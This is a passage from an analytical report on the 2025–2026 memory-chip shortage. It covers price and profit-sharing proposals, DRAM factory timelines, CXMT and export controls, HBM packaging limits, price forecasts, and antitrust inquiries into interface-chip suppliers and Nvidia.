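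Similar reasoning applies to Nvidia, whose margin accounts for much more of an accelerator's price. When HBM and packaging limit how many accelerators Nvidia can sell, a lower price would mostly benefit the cloud companies whose orders are filled first. When supply isn't limited in this way, Nvidia's margin reflects market power, and competition from Google's TPUs or AMD's accelerators should lower prices and increase sales.

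### Proposals to limit prices or profits in 2026

American buyers have mostly asked for a share of the supply. On 3 June nine US associations, whose members include cable companies, carmakers, medical device manufacturers and retailers, wrote to the Treasury and Commerce secretaries. In the letter, NCTA's *Industry Coalition Letter re Memory Shortage* (2026), they asked the government to help expand production and to ensure that memory capacity "adequately serves all segments of the market", but they did not request a price cap. Morales (2026) reported in *SK hynix, Samsung, Micron among semiconductor industry group lobbying against government intervention* that Senator Bernie Moreno had asked in April for US carmakers to be fully supplied.

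With output fixed, every chip reserved for a carmaker is one that a data centre or a PC maker doesn't get. Reserving chips could still be worthwhile if a missing chip held up something much more valuable, but then the carmaker would usually be willing to pay the market price. Nine smaller automotive suppliers have done roughly that by signing long-term agreements with Micron. Makers of cheap phones and laptops have more to gain from allocation, because they can't pass on higher memory prices without losing customers. Whether they should get memory ahead of AI companies is a political choice, and a government that gave them priority would have to police resale.

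SEMI opposed measures that "distort pricing or capacity decisions" and suggested tax credits for buyers of certain electronics. In a shortage, a credit would do little for buyers as a group. If the model's three firms can make only 45 units and every buyer gets a credit of 10, the price rises from 55 to 65. Buyers still pay 55 after the credit, and the makers receive the extra 10. A credit limited to laptops would help laptop buyers outbid others, so the government would in effect be allocating supply to them at taxpayers' expense.

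Asian governments have intervened more cautiously. South Korea planned to monitor the market and give recycled PCs to vulnerable groups, according to Tom's Hardware's *Korean government to take action over soaring DRAM costs*. Digitimes' *Beijing acts on memory price surge, AI demand reshapes device costs* reported that China's industry ministry also intervened to steady supplies.

The debate about profits has gone furthest in South Korea. In the first half of 2026, Samsung Electronics made an operating profit of 146.7 trillion won and SK Hynix made 98.2 trillion. Labour minister Kim Young-hoon called the chipmakers' excess profits "the aggregate gains created by society" (Nam, 2026, *Chipmakers face pressure to share 'excess profits' despite investment pledge*). Participants in a June forum proposed higher corporate taxes on the largest companies, public shareholdings and a fund for chip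 workers. Oh Jun-ho, who heads a basic income institute, wanted to put 100 trillion won a year of extra tax revenue and other gains from the industry into a national wealth fund. After 30 years, the fund could pay every citizen more than 600,000 won (roughly $400).

An industry official told Nam that sharing profits beyond the extra tax revenue could weaken the incentive to invest. SK Hynix's past losses of 8 trillion won are a poor argument for that view, because half of its profit for the first six months of 2026 would cover them six times over. A better argument is that the Samsung and SK groups have pledged to invest 4,755 trillion won in chips and AI infrastructure, almost ten years of profit for the two chipmakers even at the pace of early 2026. *What defines 'excess' profits and who should benefit from them* (Jung, 2026) also points out that there is no agreed way to decide which profits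 are excessive.

The Korean government can collect a lot of revenue without a new tax. By September, it expected 2026 revenue to exceed its projection by at least 50 trillion won, largely because of chip earnings (Jun, 2026, *Chip boom set to push Korea's excess tax revenue above $37 billion*). In July, it had announced that it would put the windfall into a "future response fund" to invest in AI and reduce inequality (Stan, 2026, *South Korea plans future fund from chip tax windfall*).

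A tax on profits does not make memory cheaper. The price and output that maximize a company's profit are the same whether it keeps half of that profit or all of it, so buyers pay as much as before. The tax moves the scarcity rent from the company's owners to the state, and much of the rent that Korea taxes comes from customers abroad. An industry source quoted in *US seeks share of Korean chipmakers' 'excess profits'* (Lee, 2026) says the United States wants part of the Korean companies' gains because American demand did so much to create them.

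## Would more supply end high prices?

More memory would lower prices whether the present shortage comes from an agreement, from AI demand or from both. Between September 2018 and the end of 2019, the contract price of a standard DDR4 chip fell by two-thirds after the makers had expanded. Samsung, SK Hynix and Micron are all building factories, but most of these will make little difference before 2028, and nobody knows how much memory AI companies will want by then.

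### From a decision to saleable chips

In September 2022 Micron announced a new DRAM factory in Boise, Idaho, now called ID1. It planned to invest about $15 billion and hoped to open the first clean rooms, the dust-free production halls, from 2025. By September 2025 Micron was telling investors to expect the first wafers in the second half of 2027. It later brought the date forward to mid-2027, and in October 2026 Evertiq reported that this was still the plan.

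The first wafers will add very little to supply. Christopher Moore, a marketing vice-president at Micron, said in January 2026 that "meaningful output" would come only in 2028, according to Tom's Hardware's *Micron addresses Crucial exit backlash*. Williams explains in *Micron says DRAM supply drought could last until 2028 after Crucial backlash* that Micron must first finish installing the tools, prove that they make reliable chips and get customers to accept the product. ID1 will have taken more than five years from announcement to useful output.

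The table gives rough figures for a factory costing $18 billion. Tools usually account for about two-thirds of the money.

| Step | Usual time | Rough cost |
|---|---|---|
| Design, permits and site preparation | 6 months to 3 years | up to $1 billion |
| Building and clean room | 2 to 3 years | $5 billion |
| Installing the first tools | 6 to 12 months | $12 billion, spread over several years |
| Test production and customer approval | 6 to 12 months | wages, materials and scrapped wafers |
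| Making and testing the first chips for sale | 3 to 4 months | normal production costs |

The first step can take the longest. Micron announced a factory complex in New York state in 2022 but was still working on an environmental study three years later. According to 박 (2026), *4년 기다린 마이크론 뉴욕 메가팹…2029년부터 D램 생산*, it broke ground in January 2026 and poured the first concrete in July, when it expected to start making DRAM there in 2029. By October the expected date had moved to 2030.

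On a June earnings call, Micron's chief executive, Sanjay Mehrotra, blamed slow construction, a shortage of skilled workers, complicated permits and inadequate energy supplies. Micron has reason to stress these obstacles because it is accused of withholding supply, but the New York project suggests they are real.

A memory maker can add capacity sooner if it already has a building. Micron bought a site in Tongluo, Taiwan, with 300,000 square feet of existing clean room, and expects meaningful shipments from there by mid-2027. Makers are also converting flash memory clean rooms to DRAM and upgrading old lines to processes that fit more bits on a wafer. These methods help explain how the industry could expect to ship over 20% more DRAM in 2026 with few new factories.

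### The price fall of 2018 and 2019

DRAM makers invested heavily after prices doubled in 2016 and 2017. Samsung added DRAM lines at Pyeongtaek in South Korea, and SK Hynix expanded at home and built a second plant in Wuxi, China. The industry's output grew by around a fifth in 2018. Cloud companies then cut their orders because they had built up stocks during the shortage. Phone sales were also falling.

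The contract price of an 8-gigabit DDR4 chip fell from $8.19 in September 2018 to $2.94 in July 2019 and $2.81 by the end of the year. DRAM revenue dropped from about $100 billion in 2018 to about $62 billion in 2019, although the makers sold more memory. Micron announced a 5% cut in DRAM production in March 2019, after the price had fallen by about 40%.

The US lawsuits and the Chinese investigation both began in spring 2018, a few months before prices began to fall. That timing is equally consistent with an ordinary glut and with a cartel whose members stopped colluding because the legal action scared them.

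The three-firm model shows why a fall in price can't establish whether the firms colluded. Suppose demand is 120 − Q and the firms have capacity for 60 units in total. Independent firms sell all 60 at a price of 60, while a cartel sells 55 at a price of 65. Demand then weakens to 100 − Q just as new factories raise capacity to 66. Independent firms now sell 66 units at a price of 34. The price has fallen by 43% if the firms were independent all along and by 48% if they were a cartel until the slump, a difference too small to detect reliably in real data.

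A cartel that survived the slump would have cut output to 45 and kept the price at 55. The 2019 collapse is therefore some evidence that the makers were not restricting output effectively that year, but it is weak evidence about what they did in 2017.

### What the three makers are building

The largest projects will open over about four years. Micron's dates come from its own statements and Evertiq's report, and the others come from the companies' announced plans.

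| Company and site | Main purpose | Expected start |
|---|---|---|
| SK Hynix, M15X (Cheongju) | Mostly HBM | 2026 |
| Samsung, P4 (Pyeongtaek), further lines | Advanced DRAM, much of it for HBM | 2026–27 |
| Micron, Tongluo | DRAM | mid-2027 |
| Micron, ID1 (Idaho) | DRAM | mid-2027 |
| SK Hynix, first Yongin factory | DRAM, including HBM | 2027 |
| Samsung, P5 (Pyeongtaek) | DRAM, including HBM | 2028 |
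| Micron, Japan expansion | DRAM | second half of 2028 |
| Micron, ID2 (Idaho) | DRAM | late 2028 |
| Micron, New York | DRAM | 2030 |

Few of these sites are tied to one kind of memory, because a maker can decide late how to divide its wafers among the different kinds, provided it has enough tools to make the vias and stack the chips. An exception is Micron's factory in Manassas, Virginia, which recently began making a newer version of DDR4 for cars, medical devices, industry and defence. Some of the extra supply will therefore go to buyers who still need the old standard.

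DRAM makers were slow to raise capital spending. TrendForce's *Memory Industry to Maintain Cautious CapEx in 2026* (November 2025) put the industry's total at $53.7 billion for 2025 and $61.3 billion for 2026. TrendForce expected the increase to go mainly into better processes and HBM and to add little to output.

Micron has since greatly increased its spending plans. In March 2026 it said it would spend more than $25 billion in its fiscal year to August, according to Bloomberg's *Micron’s Capital Spending Growth Overshadows Booming Sales* (2026). 华尔街见闻's *美光电话会* (2026) reported that Micron now expects to spend about $25 billion in the first half of the next fiscal year alone and more in the second half, with most of the increase going into buildings. Some of that money is for flash memory. Even so, doubling its rate of spending does not fit a cartel agreement to limit new factories, though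 the increase comes well after prices rose sharply.

Chen (2026) reports in *Micron commits $250 billion to US chip buildout* that Micron plans to invest more than $250 billion in the United States by 2035 and eventually make 40% of its DRAM there. This is the company's largest and vaguest promise. Most of the spending will come too late to affect this shortage, and Micron could postpone it if prices fell.

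### CXMT and the limits on Chinese supply

CXMT, based in Hefei, is the only large source of new DRAM outside the three defendants. Its share of world DRAM revenue roughly doubled in a year, to 9%. TrendForce's *DRAM Market Bulletin* (2025) forecast that its output would grow much faster than the industry average, although expansion would slow until it finished its new plants. CXMT focuses on memory for phones but is selling more to server makers. It was still developing HBM, so nearly all of its growth adds to the supply of conventional DRAM.

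Buyers once valued CXMT for its low prices. In late 2024 Chinese makers were reportedly selling DDR4 for about half what the Korean companies charged. By 2026 CXMT had a gross margin of almost 90%, which it could hardly have earned while discounting heavily, and Digitimes reported in July that the price gap between Chinese and other DDR5 chips was narrowing. A company that can sell everything it makes at the market price has no reason to undercut its rivals, so CXMT lowers prices mainly by producing more.

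If CXMT raised its output by half, world supply would grow by about 4.5%, assuming its 9% share of revenue is roughly its share of output. With an elasticity of demand of 1, the price would fall by about 4%. With an elasticity of 0.2, it would fall by about 20%. When demand responds little to price, a shortage raises prices sharply, but a modest increase in supply also lowers them sharply.

Export controls hold CXMT back. In October 2022 the United States restricted sales to China of equipment for making DRAM with features of 18 nanometres or less, and in December 2024 it tightened those rules and also restricted sales of HBM. CXMT also cannot buy the extreme ultraviolet (EUV) machines that Samsung, SK Hynix and Micron use to print their finest patterns. It has to use more steps on older machines, which raises its costs and leaves fewer working chips per wafer. Analysts have generally put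 it a few years behind those three companies in conventional DRAM and further behind in HBM.

CXMT hopes to reduce the gap with a different cell layout, called 4F². Today's DRAM cells take up an area of about 6F², where F is the width of the smallest printed feature, so the new layout would shrink each cell by a third without finer printing. Scott DeBoer, Micron's president and technology chief, said in October that Micron had studied the idea for 20 years and found no practical benefit. Micron has an interest in playing down a competitor's technology, but CXMT has not yet shown that it can make such chips in volume.

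Western companies that avoid Chinese memory can still benefit from it. When a Chinese phone maker buys from CXMT instead of Samsung, Samsung has a chip to sell to someone else. The export controls probably make conventional memory more expensive outside China as well, because they slow CXMT's growth.

### Packaging, power and rival accelerators

More HBM will produce more accelerators only if TSMC can package them. Analysts estimate its CoWoS packaging capacity at about 35,000 wafers a month at the end of 2024 and roughly twice that a year later, with plans for more than 100,000 by the end of 2026. But accelerators have also been getting larger. A larger processor with more HBM needs a larger interposer, so fewer fit on each wafer and the number of packages grows more slowly than the number of wafers.

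If an industry has enough HBM for 100 accelerators a month, packaging for 110, electricity and data-centre space for 120, and processors for 130, it can put 100 accelerators a month into use. If memory makers then supply 30% more HBM, the total rises only to 110, because packaging becomes the limit. Only a third of the extra HBM can be used, and TSMC, which does the packaging, can charge more. If TSMC then raises its packaging capacity by 20%, the total rises to 120, and some finished accelerators sit unused for lack of electricity or data-centre space.

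The makers would not keep producing HBM that nobody could package. They could use those wafers to make about three times as many gigabytes of conventional DRAM. A shortage of packaging or electricity could therefore help PC buyers, even while it kept accelerators scarce.

More AMD GPUs and custom chips may force Nvidia to accept lower margins, but those chips need HBM too, and most also depend on TSMC. AMD designed its MI450 accelerator with 432 gigabytes of HBM4, compared with 288 gigabytes on Nvidia's Rubin. Building 100,000 of AMD's chips therefore takes as much HBM as building 150,000 of Nvidia's.

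Large orders show the scale of demand for these chips. Anthropic's deal with Google covers up to one million TPUs. If Anthropic takes them all and each carries 192 gigabytes of HBM, as Google's Ironwood generation does, the wafers used for that HBM could have made enough conventional DRAM for 36 million laptops with 16 gigabytes each.

### Can supply catch up with AI demand?

Micron expects the industry's DRAM shipments, measured in bits, to grow by a little over 20% in both 2027 and 2028. At 22% a year, the industry would ship about 49% more DRAM in 2028 than in 2026. Micron also estimated that data centres would buy more than twice as much DRAM and flash in 2026 as two years earlier, an average increase of over 41% a year. Their purchases can keep growing at that rate only if less memory goes to phones and PCs, or if they pay enough for manufacturers to add capacity sooner.

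AI companies have also tried to reserve supplies well in advance. In October 2025 OpenAI signed letters of intent with Samsung and SK Hynix that envisaged up to 900,000 DRAM wafers a month for its Stargate data centres, about 40% of world output at the time. The letters did not commit OpenAI to buy that much, but such announcements can still raise prices because other buyers rush to secure their own supplies.

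Estimates of the shortfall vary widely. Micron's chief executive said in December 2025 that the company could meet only half to two-thirds of demand. UBS expected demand to outpace supply by 17 percentage points through 2027 (Zafar, 2026, *UBS doubles its DRAM price forecast as memory demand outpaces supply*). DRAMeXchange put the industry's shortfall at only 1–2% for 2026, with a larger gap in 2027.

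These figures probably measure different things. Micron's may include orders that customers placed with several suppliers at once, or would cancel if they had to pay the full price. DRAMeXchange's small shortfall probably reflects demand after high prices had already driven many buyers away. Even with an elasticity of 0.2, a 2% shortage would raise prices by only about 11%, far less than the increases of 2026. The size of the shortfall therefore depends on the price at which it is measured, and lower prices would bring back many of the PC and phone buyers who have been waiting.

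Money may limit AI demand before factories catch up. TrendForce's *Memory Prices Soar* (2026) forecast in August that the big cloud companies would raise their capital spending by 50% in 2027, and that the share going to DRAM and flash would rise from 47% to 68%. Spending on memory would then more than double, while spending on everything else, including processors and buildings, would fall by about 9%. Memory is useless to a cloud company without processors, so memory prices or orders would probably have to come down.

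Kang Kyung-soo of Counterpoint Research estimated in October that cloud companies' capital spending took more than 80% of their operating cash flow, up from less than 50% in the past. At Microsoft, the figure was 96%. According to 황 (2026), in *[아이포럼 2026]"2028년 메모리 공급 늘지만 빅테크 구매 여력 줄어*, Kang thought the companies' spending growth could slow in 2027 and approach zero in 2028, just as new factories opened.

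### When forecasters expect prices to fall

Memory sellers expect the longest shortage. Mehrotra said in September that 2027 and 2028 would be tighter than 2026 and that Micron could not see when supply and demand would balance. DeBoer suggested in October that the imbalance could last two more years, according to EconoTimes' *Micron Sets 2027 DRAM and NAND Ramp Targets* (2026). Customers who believe these forecasts are more willing to sign long contracts and pay deposits, which benefits Micron. A shortage with no foreseeable end also supports the company's defence in court.

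*Memory makers tighten supply as DRAM price rally extends into 2027* (Han, 2026) reports that Team Group, a Taiwanese company that buys chips and sells them on modules, expects the shortage to worsen in 2027. Tom's Hardware's *Team Group CEO warns memory crisis could reach point* quotes the company as seeing no downward trend in prices. Team Group knows what the makers are offering smaller buyers, who are supplied last, but it also gains if its customers buy now.

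Research firms are more optimistic. In TrendForce's main scenario of 27 November, price increases for conventional DRAM shrink through 2027, and prices level off in the second half of that year before falling in 2028, according to 第一财经's *机构：需求能见度低、供应链转趋保守，2028年DRAM合约价走跌风险升温* (2026). TrendForce also has a more pessimistic scenario. It expects contract prices for every kind of DRAM to start falling in the first quarter of 2028, according to すまほん!!'s *メモリ価格高騰、2027年後半以降終了か？* (2026). Morales's *Memory shortage could ease years earlier than RAM makers claim* (2026) contrasts this date with the much later ones that the makers give.

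TrendForce attributes the change to growing caution among buyers, who are reviewing their plans for 2027 and 2028. US policy could slow the construction of data centres, restrictions could affect where advanced chips go, and Nvidia might change how it finances smaller cloud companies. All of these reasons concern demand, and no new factory had opened early.

Kang expects prices to stay fairly stable in 2027 and fall by 20–30% in 2028. Sigmaintell, a Beijing consultancy, thinks the shortage will ease considerably in 2027 and that the market could shrink in 2029 (Chiang, 2026, *Sigmaintell*). By July, investors had already begun to worry about oversupply (Wang, 2026, *Memory shortage could turn into a glut by 2028 as chipmakers expand*).

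Research firms sell their forecasts to both buyers and makers, so they have less reason than Micron to favour one side. They can still be badly wrong. TrendForce's first forecast for early 2026 was far too low. Investment banks' bias is harder to judge, since they trade the makers' shares and may help the makers raise money. Goldman Sachs cut its target prices for Samsung and SK Hynix shares in November even though it thought 2027 could bring the tightest DRAM supply in 15 years.

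The forecasts for 2028 differ less than the headlines suggest, and none predicts cheap memory. After a 30% price cut, the DDR4 chip that cost $27.50 in October 2026 would cost $19.25, still 14 times its December 2024 price.

### Will the new supply reach ordinary buyers?

The makers could use much of their new capacity for HBM. If they processed 15% more wafers while HBM's share rose from 25% to 35%, they would have slightly fewer wafers for conventional DRAM than before, and its supply would grow only through process improvements. Micron expects volume production of HBM4E in 2027, and that generation will need even more wafers per gigabyte than today's.

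In 2026, however, prices were leading some makers to move capacity from HBM to DDR5, according to I-Connect007's *Higher DDR5 Profitability Intensifies Capacity Crowding, Strengthening HBM3e Pricing Momentum in 2026*. It reported that HBM3E had once sold for four to five times the price of server DDR5, and that TrendForce expected the difference to narrow to one to two times by the end of the year. By mid-2026 HBM and DDR5 were close to the same price, although TechInsights estimated that HBM cost about three times as much to make.

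That is unlikely to last. Makers can threaten to use their wafers for conventional DRAM unless HBM buyers pay more, as Wccftech explains, and Micron has already agreed on large price increases for most of its 2027 HBM. New factories may therefore serve AI first. But if HBM orders fell, makers would move wafers back to conventional DRAM, and it would become cheaper too.

Long contracts raise a similar worry, because new factories may have nothing left to sell to small PC makers without one. By late September, Micron had promised more than three-quarters of its 2027 output and was mostly negotiating over 2028. Its 26 multi-year agreements, some running to 2031, should bring in more than 35% of its revenue through 2030.

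But a customer with a contract also stops competing for the rest of the supply, so contracts make shortages worse and gluts better for the remaining buyers. Suppose buyers want 120 units at the usual price and the makers have 100, so 17% of demand goes unmet. If some buyers have contracts for the 40 units they need, the others want 80 units and can get only 60, which leaves 25% of their demand unmet. If supply later rises to 130, the buyers without contracts can choose from 90 units when they want 80, a surplus of 12.5%, compared with 8% if nobody had a contract.

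Buyers who signed contracts with Micron may miss the lowest prices because those contracts set price floors. Micron said in June that the floors would give it gross margins well above its best quarter in any earlier cycle, which was about 61% in 2018. At its recent margin of 87%, memory that sells for $100 costs Micron $13 to make. A 61% margin would mean a price of about $33, so the floors must be higher than that unless Micron's costs fall. Customers have put up $32 billion in deposits and other security, so it would be expensive for them to walk away if the market price dropped below the floor.

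The makers might also stop building long before prices approach costs. In the earlier model, even independent firms stop adding capacity while the price is well above full cost, and the plaintiffs allege that the real makers went further and delayed factories together. Investors may also encourage restraint. Micron plans to return all its excess cash to shareholders over time, mainly by buying back shares, starting in December 2026. That cash will not fund new clean rooms, although Micron is also increasing its investment.

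Limiting output has given memory makers only partial protection from gluts. When the industry had more producers, overproduction drove Germany's Qimonda into insolvency in 2009 and Japan's Elpida in 2012. With three large makers left, the 2019 downturn was milder. Micron's gross margin dropped below 30%, but SK Hynix still made an operating profit of 2.7 trillion won that year. In 2023 the makers cut output too late to prevent heavy losses.

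Concentration didn't prevent gluts, because the makers had to commit to factories years before they knew what demand would be. Fleischer quotes the research firm IDC, which suggested in December 2025 that the move of wafers to AI could be permanent. That could happen if AI companies keep buying, but the factories due in 2027 and 2028 will open even if they don't. A maker that has already paid for a factory will usually run it as long as the price covers the cost of making each extra chip. Prices are most likely to come close to costs again if AI spending falls after those factories open.

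## How competition authorities have approached chip markets

No competition authority appears to have announced an investigation into the DRAM prices of 2025 and 2026. The closest case is a criminal inquiry in South Korea and the United States, in which the DRAM makers are the alleged victims of three suppliers of a small component on memory modules.

A competition authority seeking to act on memory prices could look for a cartel, negotiate with the manufacturers, attach conditions to a merger or accuse a dominant firm of abusing its power. Each approach requires different evidence, and high prices alone are seldom enough.

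### Cartel enforcement: the interface-chip inquiry

On 15 July 2026 prosecutors in Seoul searched the Korean offices of Montage Technology of China, Renesas Electronics of Japan and Rambus of the United States. They suspect the three companies of agreeing on the prices of memory-interface chips. A server's memory module holds too many DRAM chips for the processor to drive directly, so one interface chip, the registering clock driver, relays the processor's commands to them. Other interface chips, called data buffers, relay data.

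According to 凤凰网, the prosecutors found the lead themselves and took employees' phones and company files. They want to find out whether the three suppliers exchanged information, when and how widely they colluded, and whether their customers paid more as a result. Those customers include Samsung, SK Hynix and Micron.

Montage had 36.8% of the market in 2024, Renesas 36.0% and Rambus 20.5%, according to 唐 (2026), *晶片業爆震撼彈！中美日3家龍頭企業遭南韓檢方搜索*. These shares alone give an HHI of about 3,070, somewhat higher than DRAM's. CPM, an American law firm seeking clients for a lawsuit against the three companies, says Rambus supplies 40% of registering clock drivers for DDR5. That agrees with what Rambus told investors in 2025, according to Statementdog's *Rambus Inc (RMBS) 2025 Q3 法說會逐字稿*. Rambus's 20.5% share is for a wider range of chips, including those for DDR4.

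*Korean prosecutors raid Rambus, Montage, and Renesas as memory-interface chip probe goes* (Hsiao, 2026) describes the raids as part of a widening international investigation. The American part of that investigation came first. On 13 January, the FBI and the US Postal Service's inspector general searched Montage's premises in California (Vasant, 2026, *US DOJ targets Chinese-owned Montage Technology in price-fixing probe*) and Renesas's offices in Santa Clara (Vasant, 2026, *US DOJ investigating Renesas on suspicion of semiconductor price-fixing*). On 28 April, Rambus disclosed that it was responding to a grand jury subpoena in a criminal antitrust investigation (Vasant, 2026).

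An American judge issues a search warrant only if investigators show probable cause, meaning a fair probability that they will find evidence of a crime. The Justice Department therefore had evidence beyond high prices, but a conviction requires proof beyond reasonable doubt. When the searches became public, Vasant could not determine which components the department was concerned about.

Neither country appears to have charged any of the three companies by early December 2026. The day after the Korean search, Montage said that no authority had accused it, its directors or its employees of wrongdoing, and that it could not predict when or how the inquiry would end, 华尔街见闻 reported. Montage has a lot to lose in South Korea, which accounts for more than half of its sales, according to Reuters' *South Korea searches Chinese chipmaker Montage Technology’s office in competition probe* (2026). Executives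 could also go to prison, and the same prosecutors have recently put companies and senior managers on trial over alleged cartels in flour, sugar and electricity tenders.

Even a proven cartel in interface chips would explain almost none of the rise in memory prices. The interface chip market was worth about $1.17 billion in 2024, or 0.6% of the DRAM makers' revenue in the third quarter of 2026. If the suppliers had overcharged by 20% on all those sales, their customers would have lost about $195 million that year. A conviction of these suppliers also wouldn't suggest that the DRAM makers had colluded with one another.

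European cartel law extends slightly beyond explicit agreements to prohibit "concerted practices", in which competitors coordinate without settling on a plan, for example by telling one another what they intend to charge. But in its 1993 *Wood Pulp* judgment, the EU's Court of Justice held that parallel conduct proves coordination only if nothing else plausibly explains it. The DRAM makers' move into HBM would not prove coordination under that test, because each of them could earn more from HBM. Near-identical customer questionnaires would be more useful to an investigator, who could search all three companies for the original.

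### Official inquiries into DRAM prices in 2026

Competition authorities in the United States, the EU, South Korea, China, Japan, India and Taiwan have not announced any inquiry into whether the DRAM makers fixed prices in the present shortage. They may be investigating in private. The interface-chip inquiry became public only because journalists learned of the January searches, and Rambus disclosed its involvement 15 weeks later. Micron has to warn its American shareholders of serious legal risks, so a subpoena would probably become public eventually.

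The private plaintiffs in California therefore cannot build their claims on guilty pleas, as buyers could in the 2000s when companies confessed to prosecutors.

The Justice Department served subpoenas on Nvidia in December 2026, but they concern illegal exports of advanced chips rather than prices, according to *DOJ serves Nvidia subpoenas related to alleged Chinese spy's data center company* (McGreevy, Gibson and Spunt, 2026). The article cites a source who said Nvidia was not the target.

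Netlist, a small Californian company, complained to the US International Trade Commission that Samsung's HBM and DDR5 server modules infringe two of its patents. In July 2026 the commission opened an investigation of Samsung, Google, Nvidia, Broadcom and the server maker Supermicro, according to DoNews' *或侵犯美国专利，美国国际贸易委员会对三星等七家公司启动调查* (2026). If Netlist wins, the commission could bar imports of the infringing memory and of accelerators that contain it. That would worsen the shortage for American buyers, though the US trade representative would have 60 days to veto the order on policy grounds.

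### Negotiation: China and Samsung

An authority can sometimes get a concession without proving a violation. Chinese phone makers complained about memory prices in 2017, after prices had roughly doubled in two years. China's planning agency, the National Development and Reform Commission (NDRC), which also policed prices at the time, raised the matter with Samsung that December. The NDRC and Samsung signed a memorandum of understanding in early 2018. They did not publish the text, but according to press reports it covered investment in China and technical cooperation.

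TrendForce saw a small effect on prices. It had expected phone memory to become about 5% more expensive in the first quarter of 2018 and lowered its forecast to about 3% after the talks. A phone maker that had been paying $30 per phone for memory would have saved 60 cents on each one. The effect may have been even smaller, because weak phone sales in China could have slowed the increase anyway. The contract price of standard DDR4, which is used in PCs, did not start to fall until the autumn.

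China then moved from talks to a formal investigation. The government had just created a new competition authority, the State Administration for Market Regulation (SAMR), and on 31 May 2018 SAMR officials made unannounced visits to the Chinese offices of Samsung, SK Hynix and Micron. In November, when prices were already falling, a senior SAMR official said the investigation had produced "massive evidence". SAMR could have imposed fines of 1–10% of a company's annual sales, but it appears never to have published a decision.

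Without a decision, nobody outside SAMR can judge whether the evidence showed collusion or was merely extensive. The memorandum is no more informative, because Samsung had good reason to placate the government of one of its largest markets whether or not it had broken the law.

Like a price cap, a negotiated discount does not increase the supply of memory if Samsung's factories are full. A promise to produce more would help all buyers, but an authority would have to check it against production records that it normally sees only in a formal investigation.

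### Merger control: Arm, Mellanox and Run:ai

In merger review, an authority has to prove only that a deal is likely to harm competition, not that anyone has broken the law. It can't use this power to break up the three memory makers that already exist. Authorities allowed the last big merger that moved the industry towards three makers, Micron's purchase of the insolvent Elpida in 2013. Blocking that sale might have closed some of Elpida's factories.

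Authorities took a harder line on Nvidia's plan to buy Arm, a British company whose processor designs go into nearly every smartphone and many server chips. Nvidia agreed in September 2020 to buy Arm from SoftBank for $40 billion. Arm didn't compete much with Nvidia, but it licensed designs to companies that did. The FTC sued to block the deal in December 2021, arguing that Nvidia could withhold, delay or degrade the designs its rivals licensed. The FTC also worried that Nvidia could learn secrets about future products that Arm's customers had shared with Arm.

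In challenging Nvidia's proposed purchase of Arm from SoftBank, the FTC focused on processors for cloud servers, networking chips for data centres and driver-assistance systems for cars. Britain and the EU had also opened in-depth reviews. Nvidia promised to keep licensing Arm's designs to everyone and to protect customers' information, but it could not satisfy the authorities and abandoned the deal in February 2022. SoftBank kept a $1.25 billion deposit. No court ruled on the FTC's theory, so the case is evidence of the authorities' concerns but does not establish how Nvidia would have behaved.

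Nvidia's purchase of the networking company Mellanox, for about $7 billion, went through in April 2020. The EU had cleared it without conditions. SAMR approved it on condition that Nvidia:

- kept supplying its GPUs and Mellanox's equipment to China on fair, reasonable and non-discriminatory terms
- did not force customers to buy the two together
- let its products work with those of competitors.

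The conditions were to last at least six years. During that time, the United States barred Nvidia from selling its best accelerators to China. SAMR opened an investigation into Nvidia's compliance in December 2024 and announced a preliminary finding on 15 September 2025 that Nvidia had broken the conditions and China's Anti-Monopoly Law. In its short statement, SAMR did not say which sales or refusals it meant. Nvidia replied that it complied with the law in all respects. If the finding rests on Nvidia's failure to supply its best GPUs, the company could have met the Chinese condition only by breaking American law. A finding that Nvidia had forced customers to buy GPUs and networking equipment together would be more serious, because export controls did not require that.

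Run:ai, an Israeli company, makes software that divides the work of a data centre among its GPUs. Nvidia agreed to buy it in 2024 for a reported $700 million. Run:ai's sales were too small for the deal to need EU approval, but Italy's competition authority asked the European Commission to review it. The Commission concluded that Nvidia probably dominated the market for data-centre GPUs. It still approved the deal without conditions in December 2024, because customers had alternatives to Run:ai and Nvidia seemed unlikely to stop those alternatives from working with its chips. Nvidia later challenged the Commission's right to review the deal.

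Merger conditions can control prices. When SK Hynix bought Intel's flash memory business, SAMR's approval in December 2021 capped the prices of certain data-centre drives sold in China at their average over the previous two years. It also required SK Hynix to keep expanding output of those drives for five years and to help another supplier enter the market. These requirements address the main objection to a price cap, that the seller may respond by producing less. SAMR could impose the conditions only because SK Hynix needed its approval, and it has no such leverage over DRAM makers unless one of them seeks to make an acquisition.

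### Abuse of dominance: the inquiries into Nvidia

American and European law allow a company to become dominant by making a better product. To prove a violation, an authority has to show that a dominant company acted to shut out its competitors or exploit its customers. Nvidia is an obvious candidate for scrutiny because of its large share of accelerator sales.

Most of the complaints about Nvidia concern its networking equipment. Suppose a customer needs Nvidia GPUs that cost 1,000 and networking that costs 100 from Nvidia or 80 from a rival. If Nvidia charges 30 more for the GPUs when the customer buys the rival's networking, the rival has to cut its price below 70 to win the sale. The rival may lose even though its product is cheaper and just as good, because it has no comparable GPU to offer.

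In a shortage, Nvidia could press customers to buy only from it without changing its prices. The fear of waiting six months longer for GPUs would give a customer an equally strong reason to do so. To prove that Nvidia had threatened to delay deliveries, an authority would need contracts, messages to customers and delivery records. Delivery records are hard to interpret during a shortage, since a customer may have waited longer because it ordered late.

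None of the four main inquiries appears to have led to a fine by early December 2026.

| Authority | Conduct examined | Latest known step |
|---|---|---|
| US Justice Department | Penalising customers that buy from rivals; pressure to buy GPUs and networking together | Press reports of questions to Nvidia and other companies in 2024; no public charge |
| French competition authority | Prices, supply limits, contract terms and dependence on CUDA | Raid in September 2023; reports in July 2024 that it was preparing charges, which it does not appear to have announced |
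| European Commission | Selling GPUs and networking together | Questions to market participants, reported in December 2024; no formal case announced |
| China's SAMR | Compliance with the Mellanox conditions and the Anti-Monopoly Law | Preliminary finding against Nvidia in September 2025; no penalty announced |

Nvidia says it wins customers on merit and they can choose whatever suits them best. When Bloomberg reported in September 2024 that the Justice Department had subpoenaed the company, Nvidia said it had checked with the department and had not been subpoenaed.

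The French authority set out its concerns most fully, in a June 2024 opinion on generative AI. It described the industry's dependence on CUDA, Nvidia's programming platform, and questioned Nvidia's investments in AI-focused cloud companies that buy its chips. The opinion covered the whole sector and made no finding against Nvidia.

A successful case could help AMD or a networking company win customers and might eventually reduce Nvidia's margin, but it would not increase the supply of HBM.

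### When a high price is illegal

American law lets a monopolist charge whatever customers will pay. In *Verizon v. Trinko* (2004), the Supreme Court reasoned that the prospect of earning monopoly profits for at least a while encourages companies to take risks and innovate. An American authority therefore has to challenge the agreement or the exclusion of rivals that made the high price possible.

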